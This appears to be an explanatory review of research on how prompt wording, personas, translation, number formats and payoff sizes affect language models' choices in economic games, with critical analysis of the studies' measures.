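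Much of the change happened at multipliers of 1 or below. The prompts for the three smallest multipliers (0.01, 0.1 and 0.25) contain decimals, which models may process differently from whole numbers. Han and colleagues partly tested this with Gemini by writing the same penalties to three decimal places instead of two, which changed its cooperation rate by about one point. Raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1, with three decimal places throughout, changed the rate by nearly ten points. Extra zeros therefore do not explain Gemini's response, but writing the penalties as words or in scientific notation might still change the result.

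### Personas that work in reverse

Each player's prompt also included either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. At multipliers of 0.01 and 0.1, every penalty in the prompt is at most 1.

| Model | Multipliers 0.01 and 0.1 | Multipliers 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
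| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

With the smallest penalties, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated less under the selfish persona, as expected, and GPT's small difference was not statistically significant. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at every penalty size.

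The interrogation story may explain part of this, because a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police by betraying the partner. Han and colleagues consider this the most likely reason for Qwen's and Grok's behaviour, but did not test it. This explanation doesn't account for why Claude and Gemini would interpret the word differently when the penalties are small. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cooperated much more under the cooperative persona at every multiplier, so the story does not lead every model to treat "cooperative" as helping the police.

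These reversals make Claude's small range misleading. Its average cooperation rate was about 39% at the two smallest multipliers and 42% at the others. Combined with the persona differences, these averages imply that its rate rose from about 28% to 52% under the cooperative persona and fell from about 50% to 32% under the selfish one, so the two changes nearly cancel. Every game in the experiment used a persona, so none of these rates measures how cooperative a model is by default. Qwen's overall rate of 43.5%, for instance, is the average of 7% under one persona and 80% under the other.

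### Five languages and a contradictory instruction

Cooperation also varied by language. The table shows the rates at the original penalties, with 40 games behind each figure.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 37% | 26% | 69% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86% | 55% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 78% | 81% | 70% | 83% |
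| Qwen3 235B | 42% | 37% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| Grok 4.20 | 88% | 80% | 99% | 54% | 84% |

No language made all the models more cooperative. Vietnamese produced Claude's lowest cooperation rate and Grok's highest. The multiplier's effect also varied by language. Across the ten multipliers, Grok's rate ranged over 86 points in English and 38 in Chinese, while Qwen's ranged over 16 points in English and 8 in French. The smallest of these ranges may be mostly chance, because ten rates based on 40 games each would differ somewhat even if the multiplier had no effect.

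A mistake in two of the translations complicates the comparison. The Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the numbers as penalties but then ask the player to maximise its reward. A model might treat a low penalty as a reward, which would leave the game unchanged. But it might instead treat the numbers as rewards. A player would then earn more by picking B whatever the partner did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), but each player would earn 6 if both picked A and 2 if both picked B. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, with the two options' roles swapped. A model that meant to defect would pick B, and the researchers would count that as cooperation.

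Claude's high rate in Chinese could come from this misreading, but we can't tell from the choices alone. Grok's rate was lowest in Chinese, so any misreading did not affect all the models in the same way. Han and colleagues kept the published prompts unchanged to match earlier work, and they do not attribute differences between the five versions to language alone. Their comparison of multipliers within each language is more reliable because the contradictory sentence stayed the same, although misreading could still be more common at some multipliers than at others. The contradiction can't explain why GPT cooperated 86% of the time in English and only 50% in Vietnamese, since neither prompt contains it.

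### How to check a translated game

The prompts came from *FAIRGAME*, a software framework that Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) built for running games between models. The researchers translated each prompt by machine and had a native speaker edit the result. A reviewer who reads for natural phrasing can easily miss an error such as "maximise your reward", because the sentence reads well and is wrong only when compared with the payoffs.

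Back-translation can reveal such errors. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the prompt back into English, and researchers compare the two English versions. Here, they would have seen "maximise your reward" where the original instruction was to minimise a penalty. But a helpful translator may correct the contradiction without mentioning it, and an automatic similarity score may drop only slightly when one word changes.

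Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, used back-translation to choose among translations of 600 questions about personal relationships and work. For each question and language, a model produced 32 translations and translated each one back into English four times. From the five translations whose back-translations were most similar to the original on average, Won and Hu kept the one with the most consistent similarity scores. Average similarity ranged from 0.876 for Japanese to 0.976 for Spanish. They repeated their analysis using only translations that scored at least 0.95, which left 139 questions in Japanese and 463 in Spanish. The main results held, so poor translations probably did not produce them.

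*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) combined similarity scores with spot checks by two bilingual speakers. It also repeated the experiment with translations from Google Translate and found the same main pattern. Using a second translator helps because two systems are unlikely to make all the same mistakes.

Games allow a more direct check, because a correct translation must produce the same payoff table. Bilingual reviewers could fill in the table from the translation alone, state the player's goal and say which option is better for the player against each move. The Arabic and Chinese prompts would probably have failed the question about the player's goal. Researchers could ask the model the same questions in each language to see how it interprets the prompt. They could also correct the faulty sentence and rerun the games. Han and colleagues spent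 less than $160 on their entire study, so repeating two of the five languages would be cheap.

### The language a model reads and the language it writes

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) kept the instructions in English instead of translating them, and told models to bargain in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati. Four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic played in pairs, dividing 100 units in each of 360 ultimatum games per language.

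| Bargaining language | Average first offer | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

First offers were also lowest in Punjabi under three other versions of the instruction, including one written in the bargaining language, so one odd phrase is unlikely to have caused the difference. But the original instruction told models to speak and bargain only in the named language and to "negotiate accordingly". A model could interpret that as a request to imitate how Punjabi speakers bargain, which would change the task's meaning as well as its language. The English games had no such line, so comparing Punjabi with Hindi or Gujarati is fairer than comparing it with English. A low offer may also reflect a guess about what the other player will accept, as in any ultimatum game.

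Translating a whole prompt usually changes both the language a model reads and the language it writes. Li, Kang and De Bie varied the two separately, though they studied moral judgement rather than economic games. Nine reasoning models read 847 personal conflicts from an English-language Reddit forum and decided whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. The models read each story in English and in Chinese, and had to reason in each language for both versions.

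Switching the language of the reasoning while keeping the story's language fixed moved the share of "in the wrong" verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points across models. Switching the story's language while keeping the reasoning language fixed moved it by 3.5 points. In a second set of 1,048 dilemmas, originally in Chinese, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3.

One version of the instruction to reason in Chinese also told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which may have affected the results separately from the change of language. Some models also ignored instructions to reason in English about Chinese stories. When Li, Kang and De Bie looked only at models that mostly complied, the effect of the reasoning language in the second set was about 1.6 times that of the story language, down from about twice. Their experiment covers only one pair of languages, but the same design would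 work for a dictator game. If the way a model split the money depended on the language it reasoned in, correcting the translated rules would not be enough to make it consistent.

Researchers also cannot test the effect of a language by asking a model, in English, to play a native speaker. Won and Hu compared this shortcut with holding the whole exchange in the other language. They asked eight models for advice about interpersonal problems, with a choice between confronting the other person, withdrawing, or a less direct approach such as mediation. In English with no persona, the models chose confrontation 34.1% of the time. Across twelve other languages, the rate was 28.8% when the exchange was in the language itself and 32.3% when the models played a native speaker in English. The persona reproduced only about a third of the average shift. Won and Hu did not compare either method with real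 speakers' answers, so their results do not show which is more realistic.

### Do people respond to larger stakes?

People sometimes cooperate less when more money is at stake. In a 2016 experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues, 162 Japanese students played 30 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with stakes of 100, 200 or 400 yen. Each player could keep the money or give it up so that the partner received twice as much. Giving cost the player the full stake whatever the partner did, and students gave less often as the stake rose.

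This looks like the fixed moral cost described earlier. A student who would pay up to 150 yen to do the right thing would give at a stake of 100 but not at 200. But a fixed moral cost should also have mattered when different people faced different stakes, and Yamagishi and colleagues found no effect of stake size there. The students may have seen 100 yen as a cheap price for doing right only because they could compare it with 400.

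Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025), in *Homo-silicus*, repeated the experiment with four older models and did not find the human pattern. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 defected most of the time at every stake, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated slightly more at the highest stake than at the lowest. Each conversation contained three games, one per stake, and for three of the models a game's position affected cooperation more than its stake did. GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated 75% to 85% of the time in the first game and 20% to 30% in the third, whichever stake came first. Running each game in a separate conversation avoids this order effect, but it also removes the comparison between stakes that seems to have influenced the students.

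Other evidence from people is mixed. Polachek and colleagues cite one study that found no important effect of stakes in a television game similar to the prisoner's dilemma, and two that found less cooperation on another show when more money was at stake. Han and colleagues describe the effects in most human experiments as modest. For example, dictators give a slightly smaller share as the amount grows, and contributions to public goods change little. None of these results resembles Grok's 64-point range, much of which comes from multipliers below 1.

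Changing the stakes also differs from changing the units, because 400 yen buys more than 100 yen and people who respond to the difference are responding to a real consequence. A stricter test for models would keep the amount the same and change only how the prompt expresses it, such as $2 in one version and 200 cents in the other. Einwiller and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared "BTC" with "Bitcoin", and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed it.

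### Counts and percentages

Number format can also affect how a model treats information about its partner. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) had models decide whether to give part of their money to a partner. The prompt gave the population size (40, 200 or 1,000) and how many people had reported the partner for behaving badly (1, 5 or 25).

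When the prompt gave only these counts, most of the models tested gave less often as the number of reports rose, but Wu and Xiao detected no effect of population size. When the prompt also stated the percentage, both models tested responded to population size too. They treated cases with the same percentage similarly, such as one report among 40 people, five among 200 and 25 among 1,000, which are all 2.5%.

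The percentage added no information, because anyone could calculate it from the two numbers already in the prompt. Either response might be sensible on its own. Five complaints are a warning however large the population is, but they may seem less serious if 995 other people did not complain. A player with a settled view of whether the number or the share of complaints matters more should respond the same way with or without the percentage.

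Wu and Xiao note that people also often focus on the number of cases and neglect the total, but their experiment had no human players. In the main comparison, the prompts with percentages also used more direct language than those with counts, which weakens the evidence for a format effect. Wu and Xiao therefore compared how strongly the models responded to population size within each set of prompts, where the language stayed the same. They also tested a few closely matched prompts that differed only in the added percentage. The effect may not last across model updates, because one version of a model responded strongly to percentages and another did not.

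## What does a persona change, and can it count as a failed test?

A persona describes who the model should be, such as "You are selfish" or "You are a 45-year-old nurse". Whether a changed choice counts as a failed invariance test depends on the content of the persona. A model that chooses more selfishly when told "You are selfish" is following an instruction, so it has not failed. An age or a name includes no instruction about how to choose, so a change is harder to excuse. A role such as industrialist or activist is less clear, because it implies particular interests.

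### What a stable preference predicts

Suppose a model with no persona splits $10 evenly because it gives weight to the recipient's payoff. If the prompt tells it to be selfish, it should keep most or all of the money, because the user has asked it to act as somebody with a different preference, much as a generous actor can play a miser. Researchers can test whether the model plays the role consistently. It should give about the same amount when the prompt says "self-interested" instead of "selfish", and it should accept any positive offer in an ultimatum game. The personas that worked in reverse at small payoffs in Han and colleagues' experiment fail this kind of test, unless the interrogation story explains them.

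A role specifies whose interests the model should pursue. If the prompt also lists the role's payoffs, it describes those interests twice. Adding the role should change little if the two descriptions agree. If they conflict, a stable preference doesn't determine which one the model should follow, so the prompt needs to specify that.

Incidental details about a persona should not affect the model's choices if it is choosing for itself. Income is a partial exception, since $10 is worth less to a rich dictator than to a poor one. But if researchers want the model to predict how a particular person would choose, it should use any detail that helps.

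Some personas are hard to classify. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) had four open models play a repeated game in which each player chooses to split a prize or steal it. "Prosocial" and "principled" characters cooperated most consistently, while "analytical" ones were more likely to exploit their partner. Nobody told the analytical characters to be selfish, but the word may suggest someone who calculates their own gain.

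### Telling a model to be selfish or generous

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* changed a single persona word in a dictator game played by Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave away an average of 46.4% of the money with no persona, 49.1% with a generous persona, and 22.1% with a selfish one. Both personas changed giving in the expected direction, but a purely selfish dictator would have given nothing.

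In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, an early test of the same idea, Phelps and Russell (2024) gave three versions of GPT-3.5 fifteen role prompts, three in each of five groups. The selfish group, for example, contained a cunning strategist, a shrewd businessperson and a calculating politician. They paired each prompt with 30 random combinations of surface features, such as option order, action labels and capital letters, which made 450 simulated players.

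The players took part in a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. The table shows average cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Role group | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Cooperative | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Control | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Selfish | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Competitive | 0.03 | 0.34 |

The groups rank in a sensible order in both games. A selfish player may cooperate early in the prisoner's dilemma to win the partner's cooperation later, so the higher rates in that game are not necessarily mistakes. Altruistic players were harder to keep in character. With the two older versions of GPT-3.5, they cooperated less when their partner defected, but with the newest version they cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever the partner did.

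The dictator-game prompt also told every player that the goal was to earn money for themselves. The altruistic players therefore had conflicting instructions, and the control group's low score may reflect that instruction more than any default attitude of the model.

### Roles with interests of their own

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* tested what happens when a role and a payoff table favor different choices. Four copies of a model played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each made one choice without seeing the others'. The industrialist chose whether to pollute or produce cleanly, the government whether to regulate, the activist whether to campaign, and the citizen whether to buy green or cheap products.

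The study used 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, the four green choices together form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. In the other 12, the four opposite choices form one. The researchers ran every scenario five times with and without personas, and with the payoffs shown or hidden. The table shows how often the four players reached an equilibrium when they could see the payoffs.

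| Model | 12 polluting scenarios, personas | 12 polluting scenarios, no personas | 41 green scenarios, personas | 41 green scenarios, no personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 65% | 98% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |

The study concludes that personas override incentives. The two Qwen models' results in the polluting scenarios fit that conclusion, but the neutral prompt also told players to choose "based on the payoff information provided", an instruction missing from the persona descriptions. Some of the 90-point difference may therefore come from telling the model to follow the payoffs.

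In the green scenarios, Qwen2.5 32B's rate of reaching equilibrium fell from 75% with personas to 17% without them. If removing the personas had simply let the models follow their incentives, they should have kept reaching equilibrium there too.

It is also unclear whether the players were following their roles. The industrialist persona prefers "profitability and flexibility", but also worries that scandals could bring harsh regulation. In a debt-crisis scenario, the industrialist earns between 9.5 and 15 by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, whatever the others do, so the role and the payoffs mostly favor the same choice. In one published reply, Qwen2.5 7B chose to pollute while playing the industrialist and cited the payoffs.

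There can be many such choices even when the rate is 0%, because one activist who campaigns is enough to break a polluting equilibrium. With personas and visible payoffs, no group in the polluting scenarios made all four green choices either, so every group was split. These figures cannot show how often an individual player gave up money to stay in character.

In the polluting scenarios with hidden payoffs, all four players chose green in 28% to 58% of games with personas, depending on the model, and in 15% to 27% without. This is the clearest sign that the personas led players away from the payoff-maximising choice, but the players had to infer the payoffs from a story.

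The researchers also report testing seven formulations of the personas, although the study's appendix describes only five variants of the default: a fuller rewording, a bare role label, a crude stereotype, synonyms for the role names, and an added instruction to maximise the payoff and use the persona only for style. Each scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes across the formulations, and sometimes as many as five.

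The study treats this as sensitivity to prompt wording, but only the rewording and the synonyms are close to surface changes. The stereotype gives the industrialist different interests by making him a profit-maximiser who sees regulation as a threat. The study also says the variation is not random, but the statistical test it cites compares one model with another, rather than comparing different formulations with repeats of the same formulation.

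### Age, income and personality type

*Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) tested persona details that mostly don't tell the model how to behave. Ten models each played 10,000 dictator games, and Ma added a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, as a check. Every game had a new random character with an age, gender, education, income, marital status, occupation and one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. Ma then estimated how much each detail changed the share the model gave away.

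The effects did not follow a clear pattern across or within model families. A higher household income made the Gemma 2 models and two of the three Llama 3.1 models more generous, but Qwen2.5 72B less generous. Making the character female had a significant effect in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B but not in 70B. Age had a significant effect in only two of the eleven models.

In Ma's summary, no demographic detail or personality trait significantly affected how much GPT-4o gave. But the model did give more when the prompt said the players would meet afterwards, and less when the rules allowed taking. With about 9,600 usable games, the study would very likely have detected a large persona effect.

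Ma tested whether models behave like people, and by that standard GPT-4o did badly, matching human studies on only 2 of 14 factors. The same result is encouraging as a test of invariance, because GPT-4o's giving depended on the recipient's situation and the rules but not detectably on the dictator's age or gender. The personality types are a less clear test, because describing a character as "feeling" rather than "thinking" hints at how it should treat others.

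The null results for the smallest models are much weaker evidence because they come from so few games. Ma kept only games in which the model calculated both players' payoffs correctly, which left 535 of 10,000 for Qwen2.5 7B and 773 for Phi-3 3.8B.

### Testing a persona's wording separately from its content

When a new persona changes a choice, the cause could be the character or the way the prompt describes it. *Interpolative Decoding* (Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues, 2025) offers a simple way to separate the two. It describes each personality in short standalone sentences and shuffles them. An honest and humble character, for instance, has four sentences, including "You never take advantage of others for their personal gain." These can appear in 24 orders, all with the same content.

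Yeh and colleagues had a language model divide $100 with a coworker. They made each trait stronger or weaker by exaggerating the difference between the model's word probabilities under a high-trait and a low-trait description. The model gave more as honesty-humility increased (a correlation of 0.74) and as agreeableness increased (0.49), but its giving barely changed with emotionality (−0.03). They plotted the average gift at each trait strength, with a band showing the spread across sentence orders.

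That puts the effects of content and order on the same scale. If replacing the low description with the high one raises the average gift by $30 and shuffling the sentences moves it by $2, the character matters far more than the order. If both move it by $15, researchers can't say how generous that character is. As with any rewording, they also need several replies to each order. Shuffling tests only one kind of surface change, so a full set of tests would also paraphrase the sentences.

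### Does only the default behaviour count?

One could argue that only the assistant's default behaviour can reveal a preference. On this view, everything a model does under a persona is a performance, and a selfish character's choices are no more evidence about the model than a villain's lines are about the actor. This explains why a model that obeys a persona instruction hasn't failed the test, but it also requires a default that researchers can identify.

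Phelps and Russell doubt that a model has a default behavior. They argue that it has no "intrinsic" character and that hidden text at the start of the conversation usually sets up the familiar helpful assistant. In Einwiller and colleagues' dictator games, some models became more generous under another company's system prompt, which supports this view. But developers also train models to behave as assistants, so the default does not come only from the prompt. A practical answer is to measure it under several neutral prompts. Phelps and Russell's control group had three ("You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" and a blank prompt). If a model's generosity differs between prompts like these, it has no single default to report.

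The opposing argument is that a real preference should limit how far a persona can change behavior. Somebody who cares about other people might play a miser on stage but would stop if the other actor were really losing money. Llama's 22.1% under the selfish persona could reflect such a limit, or Llama could be bad at playing the persona.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found that models have trouble playing bad characters. AI judges scored how faithfully models portrayed 800 fictional characters, and the average fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which would support the idea of a limit. But the models often replaced subtle manipulation with crude aggression, which looks more like a lack of skill than an unwillingness to harm. The study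 also had models speak as the characters rather than divide money as them.

Other evidence suggests that any limit is weak. GPT-3.5's competitive characters gave almost nothing. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) had 15 models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 characters, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 33 times more consistent than the least consistent models when answering again as the same character. But the spread of answers between characters differed by a factor of only 1.6 across the models, and it was essentially uncorrelated with consistency. A model that plays each character consistently is therefore not necessarily harder to push into a new one. However, the questionnaire asked for each character's opinions, so changing them was part of the task, and nobody lost anything as a result.

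A dictator game could test for a limit more directly by raising the cost to the recipient. Suppose a model told to be selfish can either take $1 or let the recipient have some larger sum. A fully obedient model always takes the dollar. A model that still values each of the recipient's dollars at five cents gives up its own dollar once the recipient would get more than $20. If the model switches at about the same sum under several wordings of "selfish", it has kept some concern for the recipient despite the persona. If it never switches, the default-only view is safer, and researchers should state the system prompt when they make any claim about the model's generosity.

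## How much of the variation comes from wording, and how much from payoffs?

There is no general percentage, because the split between wording and payoffs depends on which wordings and payoffs researchers test. The same wording effect can also look large or small depending on how it is measured. The most systematic study so far found that the rule linking payoffs to models' choices often differs between wordings, especially in games about sharing money, but the study's main measure can make small differences look large.

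### Dividing up the variation

Analysis of variance splits the variation in a model's choices into parts, one for each factor the researcher changed and one for each combination of factors. Suppose a model can share or keep some money, and a researcher records how often it shares under two wordings and two prices.

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing is cheap | 90% | 70% |
| Sharing is expensive | 50% | 10% |

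The four rates average 55%. The model shares 80% of the time when it gives up little by sharing and 30% when it gives up a lot, so the payoffs move the rate 25 points to either side of the average. The rate is 70% under wording A and 40% under wording B, so the wording moves it 15 points to either side.

If the effects of price and wording simply added up, the top left cell would be 55 + 25 + 15 = 95%, but it is 90%. Every cell is off by five points, which is the interaction between price and wording. Wording B lowers sharing by 20 points when sharing is cheap and by 40 when it is expensive. Squaring the three effects (25, 15 and 5) gives 625, 225 and 25, so price accounts for 71% of the variance, wording for 26% and the interaction for 3%.

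These shares depend heavily on how far apart the two prices are. If the prices were similar, changing the price might move the rate only 5 points to either side. If the wording effect and the interaction stayed the same, the squares would be 25, 225 and 25, and the wording's share would rise from 26% to 82%, even though the model would be no more sensitive to wording than before. A researcher can also shrink the wording's share by adding paraphrases that barely differ from one another.

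In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a game in which two players choose at the same time and the first player earns more if their choices match. Matching on one action, "Top", paid the first player k times a base prize, while matching on the other always paid twice the base prize. Foster also varied the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which the prompt listed them.

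When k was 2, both ways of matching paid the same. After reasoning about the game, all six models chose the first-listed action in at least 96% of their replies as the first player. When k was 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. The order of the options would therefore explain nearly all the variation in a study that used only k = 2, while there would be hardly any variation in one that used only k = 8. If a model followed both patterns perfectly in a study with both values, the payoffs, the order and their interaction would each account for a third of the variation.

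The order effect at k = 2 is also harmless in one sense, because the payoffs gave the first player no reason to prefer either action. This game does not measure social preferences, but the same could happen in a dictator game. If the first section's indifferent dictator (β = 0.5) chose a split based only on the wording, the wording would account for 100% of the variance.

### An early comparison of games and contexts

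*Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) was one of the first attempts to compare the effects of payoffs and presentation on models' choices. Lorè and Heydari combined four games with five social contexts and ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2.

The games were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, the stag hunt (in which each player does best by matching the other's choice) and the "prisoner's delight" (in which cooperating always gives a player the higher payoff). The contexts were a summit between heads of state, a meeting of chief executives, a conference on environmental commitments, a talk between colleagues competing for promotion and a chat between friends.

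The preprint *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) compares the two factors using dominance analysis. This method predicts cooperation from every possible subset of the games and contexts, then averages how much each game or context improves the fit when added to a subset. The scores add up to the fit of the full model, where 1 would be perfect. The table shows sums of the preprint's published scores.

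| Model | Four games | Five contexts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.631 | 0.246 | 0.877 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.225 | 0.232 | 0.457 |

Lorè and Heydari conclude that context matters more than the game for GPT-3.5 and that the reverse is true for GPT-4. But the two factors together explain very little of GPT-3.5's behaviour, since it mostly defected whatever the prompt said.

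For LLaMa-2, whether games or contexts score higher depends on whether the scores are averaged or added. Lorè and Heydari compared averages, which were 0.056 for games and 0.046 for contexts. The total is slightly higher for contexts, because there were five contexts and only four games.

GPT-4's result also depends on which games and contexts the study included. The games ranged from one in which defecting always earns a player more to one in which cooperating always does, about as wide a range of payoffs as two-player games allow. Most of the contexts made little difference to GPT-4, and the chat between friends accounts for about two thirds of the context total. Without it, GPT-4 would have looked almost unaffected by presentation. If the study had used only the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs would not have varied, and context would have accounted for everything that either factor could explain.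 All five contexts also change the meaning of the situation, so none of these figures measures sensitivity to wording alone.

### Fitting a rule under some wordings and testing it under another

Dong and colleagues measured portability rather than dividing up the variation. Portability is how well a rule linking payoffs to choices, learned under some wordings, describes choices under another. The rule is less portable if a change in wording makes the model give more or less, or respond differently to the payoffs.

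They used seven one-shot games, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. In the lottery choice game, the model picks one of two gambles. In the normal-form game, it picks one of two actions from a table of random payoffs. In the beauty contest, several players each name a number, and the player whose number is closest to a given multiple of the average wins a prize.

Each game had 40 payoff-equivalent environments, which told different stories around the same rules. In one trust game the money would pay for a joint marketing campaign, and in another it would open a new branch. Dong and colleagues drew the payoffs at random from the same ranges in every environment. For each game and model, they then repeated the following steps with many different selections of wordings:

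1. Pool the replies from several "source" wordings and fit a straight-line rule that predicts the choice from the payoffs alone.
2. Fit the same kind of rule to 70% of the replies under a "target" wording that is not among the sources.
3. Use both rules to predict the remaining 30% of the target replies.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of predictions are.

If wording made no difference, the two rules would be the same apart from sampling noise.

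For the last step, they used total variation distance, which compares two probability distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For example, a model might give $0, $5 or $10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 under one wording, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 under another. The average gift is $5 both times, but the distance is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and distributions with no overlap have a distance of 1.

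Dong and colleagues paired each held-out reply with its predicted value, once using the source rule and once using the target rule, and calculated the distance between the two sets of pairs. Both sets contain the same actual replies, so the distance reflects only differences between the predictions and doesn't directly compare choices under the two wordings. The rules predict average choices, so the $5 example would probably not affect the distance at all, although the wording changed the model's behaviour considerably.

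Across the four models that played all seven games, the average distance was 0.349, ranging from 0.308 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.437 for Gemma 3 12B. If a user scores the predictions against the replies on any scale from 0 to 1, switching from the target rule to the source rule can change the average score by at most the distance between the two rules. An average distance of 0.349 does not mean that wording changed 35% of choices.

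The table shows the average for each game, along with how many answers the model could give.

| Game | Average distance | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | 0.052 | 2 |
| Normal form | about 0.20 | 2 |
| Beauty contest | about 0.20 | 11 to 51 |
| Public goods | 0.464 | 301 to 2,001 |
| Ultimatum | 0.480 | 50,001 to 200,001 |
| Dictator | 0.525 | 251 to 2,001 |
| Trust | 0.525 | 1,001 to 10,001 |

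The distance is ten times as large in the dictator and trust games as in lottery choice. Dong and colleagues note that the least portable games are those that bring to mind fairness, cooperation or reciprocity. That would be a problem for measuring social preferences, since researchers use these games to measure them.

Another possible explanation is that the stories may change more about the social games than about the gambles. A bonus scheme at work is still a gamble for one person, but the trust stories turn an anonymous participant into a business partner, and one of them puts the money in the firm's account. Users might well want a model to respond to such differences.

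The number of possible answers also affects the distance. Suppose the two rules swap their predictions for two replies. In lottery choice both replies may be "A", so the swap leaves the set of pairs unchanged and the distance stays at zero. In a dictator game the two replies are probably different amounts, so the same swap changes the pairs and increases the distance. Every game in the table with hundreds of possible answers has a larger distance than every game with 51 or fewer. The number of answers doesn't fully explain the distances, because lottery choice and the normal-form game both have two answers and their distances differ by a factor of about four. But because dictator games and lotteries differ in their number of answers, comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from their social content.

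### Must aligned behaviour be portable?

Dong and colleagues treat poor portability as evidence that a model is misaligned, meaning that it does not always do what is best for its user. They argue that if only one distribution of choices, B(x), is best for given payoffs x, an aligned model must produce it under every wording.

They then argue that if a model always follows B(x), any rule that predicts its choices from the payoffs will have the same average error under every wording, as long as the payoffs come from the same ranges. The best-fitting rule must therefore also be the same under every wording. This holds even if a straight line is the wrong shape for the model's behaviour, because the line will be wrong in the same way each time. So if the source and target rules differ by more than sampling noise can explain, the model was not aligned under all the wordings.

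The argument is valid, but its assumption that there is a single best distribution is open to challenge. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when several distributions are equally good, but it is also stronger than it looks. They measure the user's benefit by its expected value, and a random mixture of actions never has a higher expected value than the best action in it. If the model is free to choose any distribution, a unique optimum must therefore be a single action, chosen every time. By that standard, a model that gives $50 in one reply and $40 in the next is misaligned even if the prompt's wording stays the same.

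The user may also care about more than the stated payoffs. Someone who delegates a decision may want the model to trust a long-standing business partner more than a stranger. The relationship then belongs in x, and the two prompts no longer describe the same decision from the user's point of view. Dong and colleagues could correctly reply that the evaluator decides what belongs in x, but the evaluator then has to justify leaving the relationship out.

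The conclusion also doesn't establish the size of the harm, which might be a few cents or the whole pot. The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because a model that always keeps all the money is perfectly portable but would serve a generous user badly.

### Why the distances are large when wording adds little to the predictions

Another result in the same study seems to contradict the large distances. Dong and colleagues predicted choices from the payoffs alone, then added a term for each wording. The added terms raised R-squared, the fraction of the variation in choices that the predictions account for, by only 0.076 on average when models answered directly, and by 0.034 when they reasoned first.

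On average, the source rule's typical prediction error (the root mean square) was only about 3% larger than the target rule's when models answered directly, and 1% larger when they reasoned first. The largest gap, in the ultimatum game, was less than 4%. So a researcher who learned how a model plays from one set of stories would predict its choices in a new story almost as well as someone who had studied that story.

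The way the distance is calculated largely explains the puzzle. Dong and colleagues first sorted the predictions into 20 bins with roughly equal numbers in each. Two predictions in the same bin count as identical, and two in different bins count as completely different, whether they are a dollar apart or a thousand.

Suppose a model playing a dictator game always gives 50% of the pot under the source wordings and 48% under the target wording, with pots between $250 and $2,000, as in the study. The two rules' predictions then differ by $22.50 on average, and most of the bins are about $43 wide. The predictions therefore land in different bins about half the time, which gives a distance of about 0.5. That is close to the actual average distance for the dictator game, even though the model's generosity changed by only two percentage points.

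R-squared has the opposite weakness. The table shows both measures for the two-point change and for a larger one. Its R-squared values assume one wording of each kind, with equal numbers of replies. Both rows leave out the random variation in real replies.

| Share given under the two wordings | Distance | Gain in R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 48% | about 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 50% and 40% | nearly 1 | 0.057 |

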